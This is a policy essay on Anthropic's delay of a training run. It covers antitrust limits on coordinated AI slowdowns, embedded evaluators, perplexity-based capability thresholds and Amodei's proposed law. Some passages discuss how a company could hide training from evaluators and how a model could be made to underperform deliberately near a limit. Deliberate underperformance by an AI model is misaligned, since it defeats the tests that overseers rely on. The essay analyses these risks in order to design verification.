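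Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but thinks candidates may exaggerate how much they care. People who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may say they came because of X, and the companies they turned down get a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good. The exaggeration might help Anthropic's example spread at first, but a rival that noticed it would have less reason to follow.

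An early delay at Anthropic shows the limits of leading by example. In a talk hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so OpenAI must have launched ChatGPT during the wait. The case shows how quickly a rival can take a market that a more cautious company leaves open, though it isn't a fair test of the Race to the Top, since Anthropic had no product then and little public influence.

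As Amodei acknowledges, Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks that drawing rivals into a race towards safer practices is not worth drawing them into a race to superintelligence.

He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall to second place and keep much of its influence. That weakens the case for staying at the frontier but makes the delay easier to justify, because Anthropic would lose less of its power to set an example if it gave up the lead for a few weeks. It is hard to say how much less, since Amodei writes only that the strategy works less powerfully from behind.

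### Anthropic's own case against going alone

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave some of the best arguments against slowing down alone.

On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

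Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It also said that the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

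An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Semafor added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulation. That is a hint of how Google DeepMind might regard Anthropic's delay, though its chief executive spoke months before the delay.

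Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In the assurance game, a rival that remembers February has a reason to lower its estimate of p, because Anthropic has already given up one promise to pause when keeping it looked likely to become expensive.

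In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had. They would also need to agree on what starts the slowdown, what ends it and who decides.

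Favaro and Clark thought it would be especially difficult to verify a pause. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose computers, and a company that secretly continued "could inherit the lead". Governments have built systems to verify arms treaties, but this took decades. One company could pause immediately, but that would accomplish much less. It "would change who the front-runner is", they wrote, without starting the wider discussion that the world lacks.

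### Does the delay contradict those arguments?

The November delay is consistent with the February policy. Anthropic withdrew its promise that it would pause regardless of what others did, but it remained free to delay, and it listed setting an example as one way it would promote higher standards across the industry. Postponing one run is also consistent with Amodei's opposition to a pause by Anthropic alone.

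The delay could also conflict with the June argument, depending on the size of Anthropic's lead. If the lead is longer than the delay, Anthropic can wait and remain the front-runner, and the delay is small enough to fit what Favaro and Clark wrote. If the lead is shorter, a rival can overtake Anthropic, which is the result they warned about. The closer the companies are, the more Anthropic gives up by delaying and the stronger the example it sets, but the more likely it is to be overtaken.

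The commenter RogerDearnaley, writing under StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to show why stopping alone can still look irrational to Anthropic. Suppose its leaders think AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. Stopping would then lower the chance that AI goes well. These numbers are the commenter's guesses, not Anthropic's estimates. On the same guesses, a six-week delay makes sense if it improves Anthropic's chance of building AI safely by more than it increases the danger of someone less careful getting there first. But every company can reason this way. If OpenAI's leaders believe AI is safest in OpenAI's hands, they have the same reason not to fall behind, and each company's confidence in itself has the same effect as enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

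Anthropic did leave itself some promises that depend on its competitors. In an appendix to the February policy, it considers a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic set out three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
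| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| One competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second promise is close to a strategy for an assurance game, since Anthropic would slow down if necessary to meet a standard that all its serious competitors had met. The third is less generous, because Anthropic wouldn't promise to delay a model to catch up if just one rival became more careful. Yet Amodei now hopes that rivals will match Anthropic's steps.

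The first promise could cover a delay like November's, though Amodei didn't cite it when he announced the delay. The "highly capable" threshold may be near, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But METR measured against a later period and didn't attribute all of the increase to AI. In a race this close, it would be harder to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

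These promises give a rival some influence over how long Anthropic waits. If the rival presses ahead and closes the gap, Anthropic is no longer bound by its promise to delay while it leads. If all the serious competitors adopt strong protections, Anthropic has promised not to fall below them, even if that means delaying again. So a rival that would like a slower race has a reason to follow, provided it expects the others to follow too and expects Anthropic to keep this version of the policy longer than it kept the last.

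## What would make matching delays lawful and checkable?

A rival has more reason to match Anthropic's delay if it knows other companies are waiting too. The companies could provide that assurance by agreeing on a delay and letting outsiders check that they keep to it. But competition law may forbid such an agreement, and not every company yet gives outsiders enough access to check. A federal law requiring delays would solve much of both problems, but Congress has not passed one, and Donald Trump says he opposes strong regulation.

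### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Breaking it can be a crime, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. Courts condemn price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output almost automatically. They judge most other agreements by weighing the good and bad effects on competition. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other not to start any pretraining run before February, their customers could argue that two leading suppliers had conspired to keep better products off the market.

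A good motive may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would need a similar argument.

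The US government has also objected to agreements that slow down new technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without a trial. A court might well treat an agreement to delay a dangerous AI model differently, because that delay could protect the public instead of exposing it to dirty air. But a company's lawyers can't be sure of that before the company signs.

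Anthropic could lawfully delay alone, and a rival that reads about the delay can decide by itself to do the same. Companies can also lobby together for a law, or write common safety standards, which courts usually treat more leniently than a limit on output. Antitrust law therefore lets rivals match Anthropic's delay, but it hinders the promises that would make matching less risky.

Even a public promise can create legal trouble if it depends on what a rival does. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had described on a public call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. Anthropic's delay doesn't depend on what rivals do, but a chief executive who offered to postpone a training run if named rivals did the same might face a similar complaint, even though the Valassis case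 was about prices.

### The waiver Amodei asked for

Constantin reported that in September Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk. Governments would need to permit the talks but not join them.

A waiver for conversations between companies might not cover what they decide. Officials could let companies compare safety methods and discuss where to set a threshold, but still object if the companies agreed not to train before a certain date.

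The strength of a waiver also depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can issue a letter saying it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, as it did for several medical suppliers early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This would be fairly quick and wouldn't need a vote in Congress. But customers or competitors could still sue, and only an act of Congress could reliably prevent that.

European law is more explicit, because the EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements mentions those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings consumers enough benefit and restricts competition no more than necessary. Companies could once ask the Commission to confirm this in advance, but these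 individual exemptions ended in 2004. Constantin points out that Europe therefore has no waiver to grant. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and defend it if the Commission disagrees.

The European Commission publishes guidance on the kinds of agreement it is unlikely to challenge. According to Constantin, the only such guidance since 2004 on standards between competitors covers sustainability. The Commission could write similar guidance for AI safety, though nobody had asked it to by mid-September. EU competition law can apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so a US waiver alone would not protect Anthropic and OpenAI there.

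### What an embedded evaluator could confirm

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. They could also reduce the antitrust risk. Training schedules are the kind of plans that worry antitrust authorities when competitors share them. An evaluator could instead report only that a company had started no training run above an agreed size.

A frontier pretraining run is hard to hide from someone with real access to the company. It occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, regularly saves copies of the model, and keeps engineers on call in case something breaks. An evaluator who could read the records of which jobs the chips were running would probably notice such a run within days. A rival would want to know more than the start date, though, and the rest is harder to establish.

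| What a rival wants to know | What an evaluator could examine | What the company could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Has a large run started? | Chip records, saved models, conversations with engineers | A run at a data centre outside the evaluator's access, or one labelled as an experiment |
| Would it have started earlier without the delay? | Dated training plans and budgets | An informal decision to postpone it for other reasons |
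| Is the company using the time for safety? | Staff assignments, security repairs, test results | Capabilities work under a safety label |
| Has it met the standard for resuming? | The written standard and the evidence for meeting it | Doubts that staff never wrote down |

The companies would also have to define what counts as a new run. A developer can take an existing base model and continue pretraining it on fresh data, which some would call an update and others a new model. An agreement could instead limit the total computing power a company uses to train any one model, including earlier training, which would leave less to dispute.

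Evaluators don't currently get all of this. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which is close to what a rival would need to know about a delay. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Google, Meta and xAI have so far publicly committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of December. A data centre's owner might provide a partial check, because it can see how much electricity its tenants use. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has Anthropic as a tenant, but heavy electricity use alone wouldn't show whether a tenant was pretraining a model or running finished ones.

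Karpf doubts that evaluators will stay independent. He asks who will pay them, noting that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will probably come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

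Amodei cites bank supervision as a model, and Karpf stresses that the government requires it and backs it with fines. One of the main American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises. Industry money is therefore acceptable if the industry can't choose the supervisor or withhold the fee. Anthropic's current agreement with METR lacks that protection. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators, and such a law could add the protection, but the difference in pay would remain.

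### Perplexity as a threshold

An evaluator can see whether a training run has begun, but a rule based on capability also needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

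A small example shows how the score works. Suppose a model reads "Water" and has to predict the next four words of "Water boils at 100 degrees". It gives the correct words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

*perplexity = (1 ÷ 1/256)^(1/4) = 4*

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4. The loss in OpenAI's charts is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

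Perplexity is useful for pacing because developers can forecast it and can measure it throughout pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an agent. In 2023 OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from small runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, so a regulator could ask for a forecast before a large run began. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and considers perplexity much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural measure on which to base limits.

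Perplexity has serious weaknesses, though. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that the score depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. If a tokenizer cut the four words above into eight pieces and the model still gave the whole text a probability of 1/256, the model's perplexity would fall from 4 to 2 without any improvement in prediction. Evaluators could correct for this by scoring the model per character instead of per piece, but they would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which is suitable for tracking its own progress but a poor basis for judging its rivals.

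A neutral body could keep a secret sample and test every company's models on it. Companies normally try to look good on benchmarks, but a company close to a limit would want its model to look worse than it was, so the body would have to watch for deliberate underperformance.

Because perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, it can also miss years of progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. O’Shei adds that perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do once it has access to other software. He would test models in isolated environments to see what they can accomplish and whether they stay within the limits on their access.

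A sensible rule might set a perplexity threshold as an early warning and require those tests when a model crosses it. OpenAI's proposal could work this way, since OpenAI asks for proof of safeguards at each threshold.

### Amodei's five principles

A law could require companies to wait whether or not they trust one another. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since they would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement among themselves. Amodei presents his November outline as an early one, with five principles that he considers the minimum for an effective law:

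1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, Constantin reports. Anthropic had previously campaigned mainly for assessments of models on sale.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or other outsiders would examine the models and the company's safety work.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
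4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Agencies could block the training or deployment of a model past certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not kept up.

The speed limit is the most unusual of these. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposes that each new model wait 60 to 90 days before it can work on its successor. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six such steps a year, however fast the research becomes. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait would therefore have little effect while models take many months to build, but a large effect if AI shortened that time to weeks.

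This could happen soon. Constantin notes that Anthropic said in November it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

The rule would need to define "a much stronger model" carefully. A company that improved its model a little every week might never produce one, even if the model was far stronger by the end of the year. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed the wait. They would also need someone inside the company to see which models its researchers were using, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

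The fifth principle, which would let an agency block training, would be the strongest measure. The agency could make any frontier company delay training, as Anthropic chose to do in November, so a rival couldn't gain by having lower standards. But the agency would need tests it could defend in court and staff who understood them.

OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation had the same difficulty. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the plan's obligations have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't state. The same is true of Amodei's outline, because nobody can enforce a threshold until there is a reliable way to measure it.

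### How OpenAI's shared standards compare

OpenAI has also written that technical work inside individual laboratories will not be enough, and that companies need shared standards for when to slow or stop development. Its 30 November essay suggests what those standards might look like. The two companies' proposals give the important decisions to different people.

| | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's shared standards |
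|---|---|---|
| What they limit | How soon a new model can help build the next, and training past a threshold without better safeguards | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| How to measure it | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Perplexity as a starting point |
| Who decides | Government agencies | Developers agree on a threshold; no enforcer named |
| When they begin to slow a company | After its next much stronger model | When it reaches the first threshold |
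| Antitrust risk | Low, once Congress passes the law | Considerable, unless the government approves the agreement |

OpenAI's route could be quicker, since a few companies can agree on a number faster than Congress can pass a law. But an agreement to stop at a threshold is an agreement to hold back better products, and the companies would have a much stronger legal defence with the government's approval. The proposals could also be combined, with companies developing the measure and testing it for some months before Congress or an agency makes the threshold compulsory.

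### Who should set the pace?

Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic and would be open to revision when they got in its way. He points instead to Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she led under President Biden, could already do much more to enforce existing rules and hold companies liable for harm. From the political right, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

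The November outline answers part of Karpf's September criticism because it would let public officials overrule companies, including Anthropic. Khan's approach would take a long time to slow a training run, because enforcement usually follows harm. Under the outline, though, Anthropic would still have unusual influence over the rules. It wrote the outline and helped develop the practices the law would require, and regulators would depend on a small number of experts, many of whom have worked for or with the companies. Lawmakers could reduce that influence by taking advice from people with no stake in the companies and giving the agency enough money to hire its own experts.

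Karpf also says Anthropic consistently supports the kind of regulation that gives it an advantage. If the law required evaluators, audits and tight security, a newcomer would have to build these, while Anthropic already has much of this in place. A large company can also spread the cost over far more sales.

Some of the rules would entrench the leaders more than others. The cost of audits falls hardest on new companies. A block at a capability threshold would first stop whichever company got there first, giving its rivals time to catch up. The effect of a 60-day wait is less clear, because it would also slow followers whose new models were much stronger than their previous ones. Congress could apply the wait only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait. Penalties could also depend on a company's size. In June, Anthropic proposed fines linked to a company's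 global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

Other critics think the rules would do far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September, Häggström had said that the driver needed to stop, but that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, Häggström thought 85 would have been more accurate.

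Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. But the actual delay would probably be shorter than the total, because researchers could keep working with older models. In Lifland's modelling, the legal wait causes a delay of months.

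Amodei rejects a complete stop, so whether his law would be enough depends mostly on the fifth principle. If agencies could block a model's training until its developer had solved the safety problems, the delay could last for years. Häggström's criticism applies most strongly to the fixed waits, which end after a set number of days regardless of what researchers have found.

### What Washington has agreed to

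The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its six signatories to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*; Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

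The accord could still help with a delay. Its auditors might one day confirm when training runs start, and its signatories promised to develop common standards and best practices. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has suggested they discuss perplexity as part of that work. Open Magazine reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Trump's statements on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. An agency that could forbid a training run would surely count as robust regulation. Trump might accept an antitrust waiver more easily, because it would remove a legal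 obstacle for companies without creating a regulator.

Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, Stanton reports, but Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, and the party seems to have concluded from the midterms that voters are unhappy about AI. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so any bill with real power over training would need either his signature or many Republican votes. Even a quick agreement would probably come too late to affect runs that start in January.

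### The dispute over state laws

Any federal bill will also have to settle whether it preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. California and New York already have laws on frontier AI safety. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a Republican proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI and put no federal rules in place of theirs. The White House has since proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulatory body, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress has not enacted it.

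Quartz reported that in June Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees. He would let Congress override states on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content, but only as narrowly as possible on frontier safety. Critics have a reason to watch the details because of the leaked bill that Anthropic promoted earlier.

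Republicans might accept some federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. If those rules required only audits and reports, companies would escape stricter state laws without having to slow down. Giving up some state laws might be worth it if the federal rules included a power to delay training, since a single state would struggle to slow an industry that can train its models elsewhere.

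### Britain and the G20

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. British prime minister Andy Burnham reportedly plans to seek a G20 agreement on AI safety in 2027. That would at least involve China's government, because the G20, a group of large economies, includes China as well as the United States and the European Union. The US–China hotline for AI incidents could be a modest starting point.

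G20 declarations require consensus and aren't legally binding. Trump could block or weaken any wording he disliked, and China is unlikely to endorse a speed limit that keeps it behind. A declaration could more realistically support common ways of testing models, or ask competition authorities to explain which safety agreements they would allow. Such guidance would help under European law, where companies have nobody to ask for a waiver. But G20 leaders usually hold their summit late in the year, many months after Anthropic's postponed run could begin.
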